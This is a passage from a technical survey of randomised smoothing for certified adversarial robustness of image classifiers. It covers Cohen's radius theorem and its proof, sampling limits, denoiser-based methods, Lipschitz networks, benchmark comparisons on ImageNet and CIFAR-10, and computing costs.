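Vote shares change slowly because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs come from overlapping distributions. If a perturbation v is short compared with σ, the distributions around x and x + v almost coincide, and any set of images has nearly the same probability under both. The comparison is with σ because the noise has a standard deviation of σ along any single direction, including that of v. The full noise vector is much longer. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values and σ = 0.5, its ℓ2 length is typically about 194, while the certified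 perturbations have a length of 2 or less.

### Three bounds for the same vote

The first guarantee came from differential privacy, a framework for publishing results from a database without revealing anyone's record. A differentially private algorithm adds enough noise that changing one record hardly affects the distribution of its outputs. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated an image as a database and its pixels as the records. If the noise meets the privacy definition with parameters β and γ, then for every class c and every permitted change from x to x′,

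P( f(x + z) = c ) ≤ e^β P( f(x′ + z) = c ) + γ,

and the same holds with x and x′ exchanged. Let p_A be the top class's share of the vote at x and p_B the runner-up's. The first cannot fall far and the second cannot rise far, so the top class stays ahead if

p_A > e^(2β) p_B + (1 + e^β)γ.

This is the theory behind PixelDP, the defence that Baluta and colleagues tested with PROVERO. Lecuyer and colleagues built the first certified classifier for ImageNet by placing a small noisy autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input, in front of a pretrained Inception-v3. Its certified accuracy was about 60% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1.

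In *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) obtained a larger radius from the same vote by using the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how much two distributions differ. Moving Gaussian noise by a distance r produces a known divergence, and they calculated the smallest divergence that could give another class the most votes. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) found the largest radius that the two vote shares can justify.

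With p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the three formulas give radii of about 0.55σ, 1.91σ and 2.33σ. The formula from differential privacy never gives more than 0.57σ, however one-sided the vote. *Position* (2025) lists the same three approaches and also finds that the last performs best.

### Cohen's theorem and its proof

The theorem states that g returns the same class at every point closer to x than

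R = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. It remains true if p_A is only a lower bound on the top class's share and p_B an upper bound on every other class's share. It assumes nothing about f, which may have any architecture and may even be random.

To prove it, fix a perturbation v of length r. Let X = x + z be a noisy copy of the original input and Y = x + v + z a noisy copy of the perturbed one. The next step is to find the worst case among all base networks that give the top class a share of p_A at X, which is the network that gives that class the smallest share at Y.

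Think of someone designing this network. They must assign the top class a set of points with total probability p_A under X, and they want that set to have as little probability as possible under Y. They should therefore choose the points where the density of Y is lowest relative to that of X. At a point u, the ratio of the two densities is

exp( v·(u − x)/σ² − r²/(2σ²) ),

which depends only on how far u lies in the direction of v. The best choice for the designer is therefore a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to v:

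H = { u : v·(u − x) ≤ σ r Φ⁻¹(p_A) }.

The quantity v·(X − x) is normally distributed with standard deviation σr, so X lands in H with probability exactly p_A.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on hypothesis tests, confirms that no other set does better. Let F be any set that X hits with probability at least p_A, and let t be the density ratio on the boundary of H. The ratio is at most t inside H and above t outside it. Removing the part that F and H share gives

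P(Y in F) − P(Y in H) = P(Y in F but not H) − P(Y in H but not F)

≥ t ( P(X in F but not H) − P(X in H but not F) )

= t ( P(X in F) − P(X in H) ) ≥ 0.

So the top class's share at the perturbed input is at least P(Y in H), which equals Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ). The same argument with a half-space on the opposite side shows that no other class's share exceeds Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). The top class therefore stays ahead as long as

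Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ > Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ,

and solving for r gives r < R.

For example, if σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, then R is about 1.16. At a distance of 1, the top class might have only 63% of the vote, but it would still win.

### Tight for the vote shares, not for every network

No method that uses only p_A and p_B can certify a radius larger than R. For any perturbation longer than R, the construction in the proof gives two half-spaces, which don't overlap if p_A + p_B ≤ 1. A base network that returns the top class on one, the runner-up on the other and further classes in between has exactly the observed vote shares, but the perturbation changes the smoothed network's answer. The same argument works in every direction, so the regions certified with Gaussian noise are naturally ℓ2 balls.

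A two-class linear classifier attains the theorem's worst case. Smoothing does not change its answers, and the theorem gives the exact distance to the decision boundary for any σ. In the example with 3,072 equal weights, this distance is 1,536ε/√3,072, or about 27.7ε.

For other networks, the certified radius can be far too small. Cohen and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which f returns class 2 on an interval around zero and class 1 everywhere else. With σ = 1 and an interval from −0.66 to 0.66, class 1 gets 51% of the vote at x = 0, so the certified radius is only 0.025. But noise centred anywhere else hits the interval less often, so class 1 wins at every input and the true radius is infinite. The certified radius is small because a network with a single boundary nearby could produce the same vote at x = 0.

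### The certification algorithm

The exact vote shares of a neural network are too hard to compute, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them from samples. For an input x and a permitted failure rate δ, the algorithm is:

1. Run f on a first batch of noisy copies, usually 100, and pick the most common class.
2. Run f on a second, much larger batch, usually 100,000, and count how often this class appears.
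3. Compute a lower limit p on the class's true share at confidence 1 − δ, using the Clopper–Pearson interval.
4. If p is one half or less, abstain. Otherwise, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p).

The second batch must consist of new samples. If the same samples were used to choose the class and estimate its share, the estimate would tend to be too high, because a class is more likely to be chosen when its count happens to be high. Choosing the wrong class from the first batch does little harm. That class has at most half the vote, so its lower limit from the second batch will rarely exceed one half, and the algorithm will usually abstain.

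The last step uses 1 − p as the upper limit on the runner-up's probability, which turns the two-sided formula into σΦ⁻¹(p). *RRISE* (2026) still uses this simpler form. It certifies a smaller radius when the remaining votes are spread over many classes. With p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.1, for example, the theorem certifies a radius of 0.58σ but the algorithm abstains. Cohen and colleagues found that most of the remaining votes usually go to one class, so the reduction in radius tends to be small.

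Suppose that 99,000 of the 100,000 copies receive the same label. At δ = 0.001, the lower limit on that label's true share is about 0.989 and the certified radius is 2.29σ, compared with 2.33σ if the true share were known to be 0.99.

#### Discarded samples still count

*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that dropping noisy copies on which the network is unsure and taking the vote among the rest can produce false certificates. In its one-dimensional example, σ = 1 and a filter keeps only noisy values below −1, which get label 0, or above 1, which get label 1. At x = −0.1, label 0 has 57.6% of the remaining votes, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the filtered vote is tied at x = 0, only 0.1 away, and goes to label 1 for any larger x.

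The theorem applies to the probability of a fixed set of noisy inputs. A label's share of the surviving copies also depends on how many copies the filter keeps, which changes as the input moves. The solution is to calculate each label's share of all copies, including the discarded ones. Label 0 then has 18.4% and label 1 has 13.6%, and the two-sided formula gives a radius of exactly 0.1. Khilji and colleagues also found label changes inside radii incorrectly computed from the surviving copies alone for AuditVotes, a released system with a confidence filter.

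### The number of samples limits the radius

If all n samples have the same label, the lower limit on that label's share is δ^(1/n), which is still below 1. This is the clean-run formula from the opening section, rearranged. For n = 100,000 and δ = 0.001, it gives p_A ≥ 0.99993 and a radius of 3.81σ. This is the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify at this δ, even for an image on which the base network always returns the same class.

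More samples help very little, because the tail of the normal distribution shrinks so fast:

| Radius to certify | Unanimous samples needed at δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| σ | 40 |
| 2σ | 301 |
| 3σ | 5,114 |
| 4σ | about 218,000 |
| 5σ | about 24 million |

(Cohen and colleagues give about 100,000 for 4σ, which is roughly half of what their formula requires.)

Using fewer samples reduces the radius most when the vote is clearest. With 10,000 samples instead of 100,000, the maximum radius falls from 3.81σ to 3.20σ, but the radius for an image with 99% of the vote falls only from 2.29σ to 2.21σ. Reducing the failure rate δ from one in a thousand to one in a million has even less effect, lowering the maximum for 100,000 samples only to 3.64σ. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) analyses the trade-off between sample count and radius in general and applies smoothing to models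 that take both images and text.

If multilevel splitting could show that the top class loses only 10⁻³⁰ of the vote, the radius would be about 11.5σ. Cohen and colleagues considered Webb and colleagues' method but did not use it because it seemed to lack a formal high-probability guarantee.

The limit on the radius also makes the certificate trustworthy. The network with a hidden kink, for which DeepPAC, CLEVER and PT-LiRPA gave misleading results, changes its answer when the sum of the input changes, S, falls below −2,160ε, at an ℓ2 distance of about 39ε. With σ = ε, smoothing would also find no violations, but it would certify only 3.8ε. Certifying ten times as much requires roughly ten times the noise, and some of the samples are then violations. At σ = 20ε, about 2.6% of the noisy copies are violations, and the certified radius is typically about 38ε, just below the true distance.

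### What the 0.1% refers to

Smoothing involves two kinds of randomness, and the first is the noise z in the definition of g. The vote shares are fixed numbers, so g is deterministic, and a correct certificate covers every perturbation shorter than R, including those an attacker chooses with full knowledge of the network. A 99% vote share for the top class doesn't mean that 99% of perturbations are harmless or that g is right 99% of the time.

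The failure rate δ limits the chance that the certification run gives a wrong result because of unrepresentative samples. With δ = 0.001 and 100,000 samples, there is at most one chance in a thousand that the algorithm returns a radius within which g changes its answer. Lecuyer and colleagues likewise attribute PixelDP's failure probability entirely to estimating the vote. By contrast, a certificate with threshold θ allows a share of harmful perturbations up to θ even when it is correct.

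In practice nobody can compute g exactly. Cohen and colleagues' prediction algorithm takes a vote among noisy copies of the input, often 100, and abstains unless the top class is clearly ahead of the runner-up. It returns a class other than g(x) with probability at most δ. An attacker can still exploit the abstentions, because the top class may have only 51% of the vote near the edge of the certified ball. In a two-class problem with δ = 0.001, the algorithm would then abstain about 999 times in 1,000 if it used 100 copies. On unperturbed ImageNet photographs, the algorithm abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

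### The original ImageNet experiment

Cohen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet at three noise levels and certified 500 test images for each, with 100,000 samples per image and δ = 0.001. The table gives certified accuracy, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
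| 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |

The zeros occur because the number of samples limits the certified radius to 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.91 for σ = 0.5. A summary table in the paper lists the 19% at radius 2 under σ = 0.5, but this is impossible, and the full results show it belongs to σ = 1. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise, so accuracy falls even at radius zero.

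An ℓ2 radius of 1 lets an attacker change one pixel value by the full 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. If the attacker spreads the change over the whole image, each value moves by less than one step.

Each certificate counted in these accuracies may be false with probability up to 0.001. Cohen and colleagues also derive a lower limit for the true certified accuracy on the test images, which is 48.0% for the 49% result, at 99.9% confidence. Testing on a sample of 500 images adds more uncertainty than this, about four percentage points either way at 95% confidence.

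### Training the base network

The theorem holds for any base network, but the radius is only useful if the network classifies noisy images correctly. Networks trained only on clean images may not do this. Lecuyer and colleagues report certified accuracies near zero for networks trained without noise, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) shows a similarly sharp drop.

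The simplest remedy is to add the same Gaussian noise to the training images. Cohen and colleagues show that this approximately maximises a lower bound on the logarithm of the correct class's vote share. In their tests at σ = 0.5, training with a different noise level reduced certified accuracy, and too little noise seemed to do more harm than too much. Li and colleagues added a penalty for giving different answers to an image and its noisy copy.

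In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Li and colleagues (2019) attacked the smoothed classifier during training. The attack searches for a perturbation v that increases the network's average loss on noisy copies of x + v, using gradients averaged over several noise draws. The network then trains on noisy copies of the perturbed image. Training with noise alone raises the correct class's share at the original image, while adversarial training also raises it at the nearby images where an attacker would reduce it most. On ImageNet, adversarial training increased certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 49% to 56%.

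### Removing the noise first

Training a separate network for every noise level takes a lot of computation, and the resulting networks are less accurate on clean images. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) instead places a denoiser, a network trained to remove Gaussian noise, in front of an existing classifier. The certificate still holds because the denoiser and classifier together form the base network. A poor denoiser makes the vote less clear, which shrinks the radius but does not invalidate the certificate. The method can also certify commercial image-recognition services whose weights are secret. Its certified accuracy on ImageNet was 33% at radius 0.5, well below that of networks trained with noise.

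The weak point was the denoiser. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced it with a pretrained diffusion model, a kind of image generator that learns by removing noise from images. During its training, a diffusion model sees images of the form

√a · x + √(1 − a) · (standard Gaussian noise),

where a smaller a means more noise. Smoothing produces x + σ · (standard Gaussian noise) instead. Multiplying this by √a gives the first form if aσ² = 1 − a, or σ² = (1 − a)/a. For σ = 0.5, on the diffusion model's pixel scale, a is 0.8. The user therefore finds the matching noise level, rescales the noisy image, runs the diffusion model once and passes the result to a standard classifier.

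A diffusion model normally removes noise in hundreds of small steps, but Carlini and colleagues found that a single step worked better here. The full process produces sharper images by adding new details that sometimes belong to the wrong class, while a single step gives a blurrier but more faithful image. A more advanced multi-step method that adds no fresh noise did better still on CIFAR-10. Training on many noise levels also helped. When they trained a diffusion model only on noise with σ = 0.5, a CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 60.1% of the denoised images correctly at that level, compared with 72.3% for a model trained on the full range.

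The table shows how certified accuracy on ImageNet improved, taking the best noise level for each radius:

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecuyer and colleagues (PixelDP) | 16% | – | – |
| Cohen and colleagues (training with noise) | 49% | 29% | 12% |
| Salman, Li and colleagues (adversarial training) | 56% | 37% | 20% |
| Salman, Sun and colleagues (custom denoiser) | 33% | 6% | – |
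| Carlini and colleagues (diffusion model) | 71.1% | 38.1% | 13.1% |

Carlini and colleagues reached 71.1% without training or adjusting any network. The advantage disappears at large radii, probably because the diffusion model adds spurious content when the image is very noisy. At radius 3, the best specially trained network in their comparison reached 23.4%.

Part of the improvement comes from better classifiers and more training data. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, the diffusion model reached 63.0% with a large classifier trained on additional images, but only 55.7% with a smaller one trained on CIFAR-10 alone, below the 57.6% that adversarial training had already reached without extra data. The denoiser still accounts for much of the improvement, since earlier denoised smoothing had reached only about 42%. Fine-tuning the smaller classifier on denoised images raised its result to 63.8%, which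 suggests that much of the remaining loss came from differences between denoised and clean images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses this mismatch.

The choice of σ remains a compromise, because one noise level cannot suit both small and large radii. Cohen's proof does not directly extend to a σ that depends on the input, because it compares two noise distributions with the same σ, and an attacker could alter σ by changing the image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) certifies robustness without a single global noise level. It uses the diffusion-denoised classifiers of Carlini and colleagues as its base and reports strong results across a range of radii that no single σ achieves.

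## What randomised smoothing costs, and how it compares

Randomised smoothing gives a worst-case guarantee for any base network, including ImageNet classifiers that deterministic verifiers can rarely handle. But the guarantee covers an ℓ2 ball, and each certificate takes thousands of runs of the network. The main deterministic alternatives are certified training, which makes a network easier to verify, and Lipschitz networks, whose design limits how fast their scores can change. Both avoid sampling but require a specially trained network.

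### From ℓ2 to ℓ∞

The corners of an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε lie ε√d from its centre, where d is the number of inputs. An ℓ2 certificate of radius r therefore covers an ℓ∞ ball of radius r/√d and no larger one. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, and √3,072 is about 55.4, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 0.009, or about 2.3/255.

For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values, r = 1 guarantees only about 0.66/255, which is less than one brightness step.

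Converting an ℓ∞ certificate to an ℓ2 one loses even more. The largest ℓ2 ball inside an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε also has radius ε, so an ℓ∞ certificate for 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only about 0.03.

It is easy to compare radii in different norms by mistake. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) lists accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks next to certified accuracy at the same numerical ℓ2 radius. Accuracy under attack was higher than certified accuracy in every case, but the paper warns that this doesn't prove that the certificates cover the attacks.

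### Why other noise does not help much

Gaussian noise naturally certifies ℓ2 balls. Several impossibility results show that switching to noise better suited to ℓ∞ gains little if the method uses only the vote share p_A. A simple version of the argument uses only the mean and variance of the noise.

Suppose the noise moves each coordinate independently, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and let S be the sum of the moves. An attacker who raises every coordinate by ε raises the sum of the input by dε. Consider a base network that returns class 1 if the sum is less than dε/2 above its value at x, and class 2 otherwise. At x, it returns class 2 only if S ≥ dε/2. Since S has variance dσ², Cantelli's inequality (a one-sided version of Chebyshev's) gives

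P(S ≥ dε/2) ≤ dσ² / (dσ² + d²ε²/4) = 4σ² / (4σ² + dε²).

Class 1 therefore has at least a share dε²/(4σ² + dε²) of the vote at x. By the same calculation, class 2 has at least this share after the attack. If p_A is smaller than this share, a method that knows only that the top class has at least p_A of the vote cannot certify ε, because this network would be a counterexample. Rearranging gives

ε ≤ (2σ/√d) √( p_A / (1 − p_A) ).

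For p_A = 0.99, the limit on the certified radius is 19.9σ/√d, while Gaussian noise certifies a radius of 2.33σ/√d. A better noise distribution might improve the constant, but the radius would still shrink like 1/√d.

Correlating the noise across coordinates doesn't avoid the problem, because the attacker can choose which coordinates to raise and which to lower. Averaged over all sign patterns, the variance of the signed sum of the noise equals the sum of the individual variances. At least one pattern therefore works as well for the attacker as it would if the noise were independent.

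Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved a general result of this kind. It covers ℓp distances with p > 2, which lie between ℓ2 and ℓ∞. If a noise distribution gives robustness at radius ε for every base classifier, then for 99% of the coordinates its mean square must be at least proportional to

d^(1−2/p) ε² (1 − Δ)/Δ²,

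where Δ is the gap between the top two classes. For ℓ∞ the exponent of d is 1, so the standard deviation must grow like ε√d. To certify 8/255 on an ImageNet photograph with p_A = 0.99, Gaussian noise would need σ = 5.2, about five times the whole range from black to white.

Kumar and colleagues (2020) showed in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that, with independent, identically distributed noise, the largest certifiable ℓp radius shrinks like 1/d^(1/2−1/p), and that Gaussian noise gives essentially the best dependence on d. Wu and colleagues extended the result in 2021 to a much wider family of continuous, symmetric distributions.

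All of these limits are relative to the amount of noise, so they would matter less if larger images tolerated more of it. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) attributes this hope to Cohen and colleagues. It has some basis, because averaging each 7 × 7 block of a 224 × 224 photograph gives a 32 × 32 image with one seventh of the noise, which exactly offsets the larger √d. But the classifier then has to recognise the image at this lower resolution.

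Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, also required the noise to leave enough information for classification. Under their conditions, no method that uses only p_A can certify useful accuracy at ℓ∞ radii much above 1/√d, or at ℓ1 or ℓ2 radii above some constant. In their experiments, the achievable ℓ1 radii were of the same order on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, even though ImageNet images are larger.

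### Using more than the vote share

These results leave open whether a method could do better by measuring more than p_A. Cohen and colleagues' one-dimensional example, in which the certified radius is 0.025 and the true radius is infinite, shows why it might. The base network in the example returns class 2 only on an interval centred on the input, so by symmetry a small shift in either direction hardly changes the vote. Cohen's radius is limited by the possibility that the network instead has a single flat boundary, in which case the same shift would change the vote steadily. Measuring the slope of the vote share would rule out that possibility and justify a larger radius.

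*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) analyses this approach theoretically and cites earlier work in which slope and curvature information increased the radius. Double-sampling randomised smoothing, another proposal, measures the vote under a second noise distribution. The drawback is the extra computation. Yang and colleagues mention an algorithm that uses many more measurements of the base classifier but is 100 times slower than algorithms that use only p_A.

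### Lipschitz networks

CLEVER estimates how steeply a network's scores can change by sampling gradients. A Lipschitz network has a limit on this steepness built into its design. Suppose that moving the input by a distance r never moves the full list of scores by more than r, both in ℓ2 distance. Such a network is called 1-Lipschitz. The difference between two scores then changes by at most √2·r, so the network's answer cannot change within the radius

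r = m(x)/√2.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that this certificate takes only one run of the network. It involves no noise or confidence level, and it covers the network the user actually runs.

Getting a tight limit for many layers is hard. Multiplying the limits of the individual layers gives a valid limit, but it can be very loose. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the tightest limit is 1, but the product is 4. After ten such pairs, the product is over a million, which makes the certified radius too small by the same factor.

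Orthogonal matrices avoid this because they rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, but an ordinary training step makes them non-orthogonal. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) instead update each matrix by multiplying it by a small rotation, computed from a few terms of a series. Once per pass through the training data, they replace each matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one to remove accumulated errors.

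Their network also uses shifts instead of ordinary convolutions to combine information from neighbouring positions. They chose shifts because they prove that a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, possibly with a change of sign. These changes allowed them to train networks with up to two billion parameters.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

Two recent smoothing methods improve on the diffusion-based approach of Carlini and colleagues. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* trains the classifier on denoised images, with the noise chosen to make those images especially misleading. With the same type of classifier, this gave 62.8% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, compared with 57.0% for training on randomly chosen noise.

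In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) first train a network to represent an image in nearly the same way at different noise levels, then fine-tune it to classify noisy images directly, without a separate denoiser.

The table compares these methods with a Lipschitz network and with the certified training results that Ladner and colleagues list. The third column converts every radius to ℓ∞:

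| Method | Certified radius | Equivalent ℓ∞ radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified training | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 2/255 | 66.0% |
| Certified training | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 8/255 | 35.5% |
| Lipschitz network (Hu and colleagues) | ℓ2, 0.14 | 0.65/255 | 81.7% |
| Lipschitz network (Hu and colleagues) | ℓ2, 0.42 | 1.9/255 | 55.8% |
| Smoothing (Lei and colleagues) | ℓ2, 0.25 | 1.2/255 | 73.4% |
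| Smoothing (Lei and colleagues) | ℓ2, 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 61.4% |
| Smoothing (*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*) | ℓ2, 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 62.8% |
| Smoothing (*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*) | ℓ2, 1.0 | 4.6/255 | 46.6% |

For small ℓ∞ changes, smoothing performs roughly as well as certified training, despite its reputation. Its 62.8% is for a slightly larger ℓ∞ radius than certified training's 66.0%, and it was measured on 500 images, which gives a margin of error of about four percentage points.

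At 8/255, smoothing would need an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. Roughly extrapolating from the drop in its accuracy between radii 0.5 and 1.0 gives about 23% at that radius, well below the 35.5% for certified training. Certified training also loses accuracy on unperturbed images at the larger radius, dropping from 83.5% at 2/255 to 57.2% at 8/255.

The certified training results give almost no information about robustness to ℓ2 changes, because they guarantee radii of only 0.008 and 0.03. Lipschitz networks seem to do best at small ℓ2 radii. The network of Hu and colleagues reaches 81.7% at 0.14, while Lei and colleagues' method drops from 83.6% at radius zero to 73.4% at 0.25. Smoothing does better at larger radii. Its accuracy at 0.5 is higher than the Lipschitz network's at 0.42, and a certificate for 0.5 also covers 0.42.

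The training data differ, however. The Lipschitz network had 512 million parameters and used additional images generated by a diffusion model. Without these images, a version with 256 million parameters reached 73.2% at radius 0.14 and 43.3% at radius 0.42. A version with 64 million parameters did better at the larger radius, reaching 45.9%, which suggests the bigger network was overfitting.

A Lipschitz network's ℓ2 certificate can also greatly understate its resistance to ℓ∞ changes. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports 42.5% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.42 for one CIFAR-10 network, which implies about the same certified accuracy for ℓ∞ changes of 1.9/255. Under an ℓ∞ attack of 2/255, the network classified 68.8% of images correctly. At 8/255, its accuracy fell to 21.0%, below the 35.3% certified accuracy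 of the best ℓ∞-trained networks in the same comparison.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Smoothing has a much clearer lead on ImageNet. At an ℓ2 radius of 1, Lei and colleagues certified 51.2% of 500 images with smoothing, while the two-billion-parameter Lipschitz network reached 22.4%. Even at a radius of 0.14, the Lipschitz network reached only 41.2%, while smoothing reached 64.0% at the larger radius of 0.5.

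Larger Lipschitz networks may narrow the gap. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0% by making the network four times as wide, and the improvement showed no sign of levelling off.

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* reports higher smoothing results, 74% at radius 0.5 and 64% at radius 1. But these come from only 100 images, which gives a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so the 74% is not clearly better than the 71.1% that Carlini and colleagues reported at the same radius in 2022.

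The choice of classifier can matter as much as the smoothing method. When Lei and colleagues reran Carlini and colleagues' method with a classifier the same size as one of their own, it certified 61.0% at radius 0.5, ten percentage points less than the original result.

Some higher figures come from methods that use a different kind of noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* lists 78.4% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 for UCAN, which uses asymmetric noise. If coordinate i has standard deviation σᵢ, the certified region is an ellipsoid, and the largest ℓ2 ball inside it has radius Φ⁻¹(p_A) times the smallest σᵢ. The 78.4% is comparable with the other figures only if 0.5 is the radius of that ball.

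### The computing time

Certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 samples took Cohen and colleagues about 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics card. *RRISE* calculates that certifying all 50,000 images in the standard test set would take over 1,500 GPU-hours, so most studies certify only a few hundred.

Newer hardware has not removed the problem, partly because denoisers add work. Lei and colleagues measured the time per ImageNet image on one data-centre GPU:

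| Method | Samples | Time | Certified accuracy at ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with noise | 100,000 | 1 min 20 s | 49.0% |
| One-step diffusion denoiser | 10,000 | 3 min 52 s | 61.0% |
| Repeated multi-step denoising | 10,000 | 52 min 20 s | 64.6% |
| Lei and colleagues, smaller network | 10,000 | 6 s | 62.6% |
| Lei and colleagues, smaller network | 100,000 | 53 s | 63.0% |
| Lei and colleagues, deeper network | 100,000 | 1 min 41 s | 64.0% |

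In the fourth and fifth rows, ten times as many samples increased certified accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. For radii well below the maximum, 10,000 samples seem to be enough.

Certification is far slower on small devices. On a Raspberry Pi 4, certifying one CIFAR-10 image with 100,000 samples took 691 seconds, even with SqueezeNet, a network designed to be small.

Hu and colleagues also argue that a failure rate of even 0.1% is too high for security-critical uses, and that reducing it would require many more images. The second point is overstated, because the number of unanimous samples needed for a given radius grows only with ln(1/δ). Still, a system that certifies a million inputs a day at δ = 0.001 could issue an average of up to 1,000 false certificates a day.

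### Predictions from a finite vote

*Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) distinguishes the ideal smoothed classifier g, which the certificate covers, from the practical classifier that users run, which takes a vote over a finite number of samples and can abstain. Every new input therefore needs its own sampling and carries its own risk of error. The practical classifier may also give an answer on one run and abstain on another for the same image.

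The number of copies needed depends on how close the attacker can get to the edge of the certified ball. In the earlier example with σ = 0.5 and a certified radius of 1.16, the top class may have only 63% of the vote at a distance of 1. Getting an answer there 99% of the time, with an error rate of at most 0.001, takes about 470 copies. At a distance of 1.1, the share may be 55%, and the same reliability takes about 3,100 copies. A developer can therefore make running times more predictable by relying on a radius somewhat smaller than the certified one.

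In deployment, the system also receives only the possibly altered image x′, not the original image x. It can still use the theorem by certifying x′. If the attacker can move an image by at most r and the certified radius around x′ is larger than r, then x is within that radius and g gives both images the same class. But this requires running the full certification procedure on every input, not just a quick vote.

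### Reducing the number of samples

Many images don't need 100,000 samples, especially if the user only wants to certify a small radius. Horváth and colleagues try 100 samples first, then 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000, and stop as soon as they can certify the required radius. They allow each of the four attempts an error probability of δ/4, much as PROVERO divides its allowed error among its tests.

*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voracek, 2024) notes that splitting the error probability evenly weakens the early attempts. Voracek's method instead uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold for all sample sizes at once, so the user can check the result after every sample. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports that, in tests, Voracek's method cut the time per ImageNet image from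 123.5 to 24.9 seconds with almost no change in certified accuracy.

Randomised smoothing can certify a larger radius by bounding each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes separately instead of giving all the remaining votes to one rival, but this normally means dividing the permitted error by 1,000. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) introduces a method that typically has to allow for only three to five classes, which makes the intervals tighter for the same number of samples.

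*Predicting the vote.* *RRISE* trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict the vote shares from the clean image in a single run. Let q be the surrogate's prediction for the top class. On a separate set of calibration images, the method compares q with shares measured by sampling and chooses an offset c so that, for a new image,

P( p_A ≥ q − c ) ≥ 1 − β − γ.

Here β allows for sampling errors during calibration and γ for surrogate predictions that are too high. The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(q − c). The guarantee is conformal, so it holds on average over images from the calibration distribution, not for each image separately. In experiments, one run replaced up to 10,000 sampling runs, and certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of the sampling result. After about 100,000 predictions, the method had saved as much computation as its training required.

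The offset c limits the radius when the vote is clear. If c were 0.02, the largest possible radius would be 2.05σ, compared with 3.20σ for 10,000 unanimous samples without an offset.

A more serious limitation is that the calibration only covers images drawn from the test distribution, so it doesn't cover adversarial images. An attacker could look for an image on which the surrogate is confident and wrong, and the system might then return the wrong class with a large radius. The original image's certificate would still hold for g, but the system runs the surrogate. *RRISE* is therefore well suited to measuring robustness on ordinary images, but it doesn't guarantee the system's answers under attack.

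*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* avoids running the network on noisy inputs. It approximates the network by a linear function near the input, calculates how noise would affect the scores, and draws its samples from the resulting distribution. This was up to 494 times faster than ordinary smoothing on a Raspberry Pi.

But its results for CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise are hard to accept. At σ = 0.5 and radius 0.5, ordinary sampling certified 0.8% of images, while the reported figure for the new method was 81.1%. That radius requires the top class to have at least 84% of the vote, which 100,000 samples would easily detect. If both figures are for the same network, nearly all the new certificates must be false for its smoothed version.

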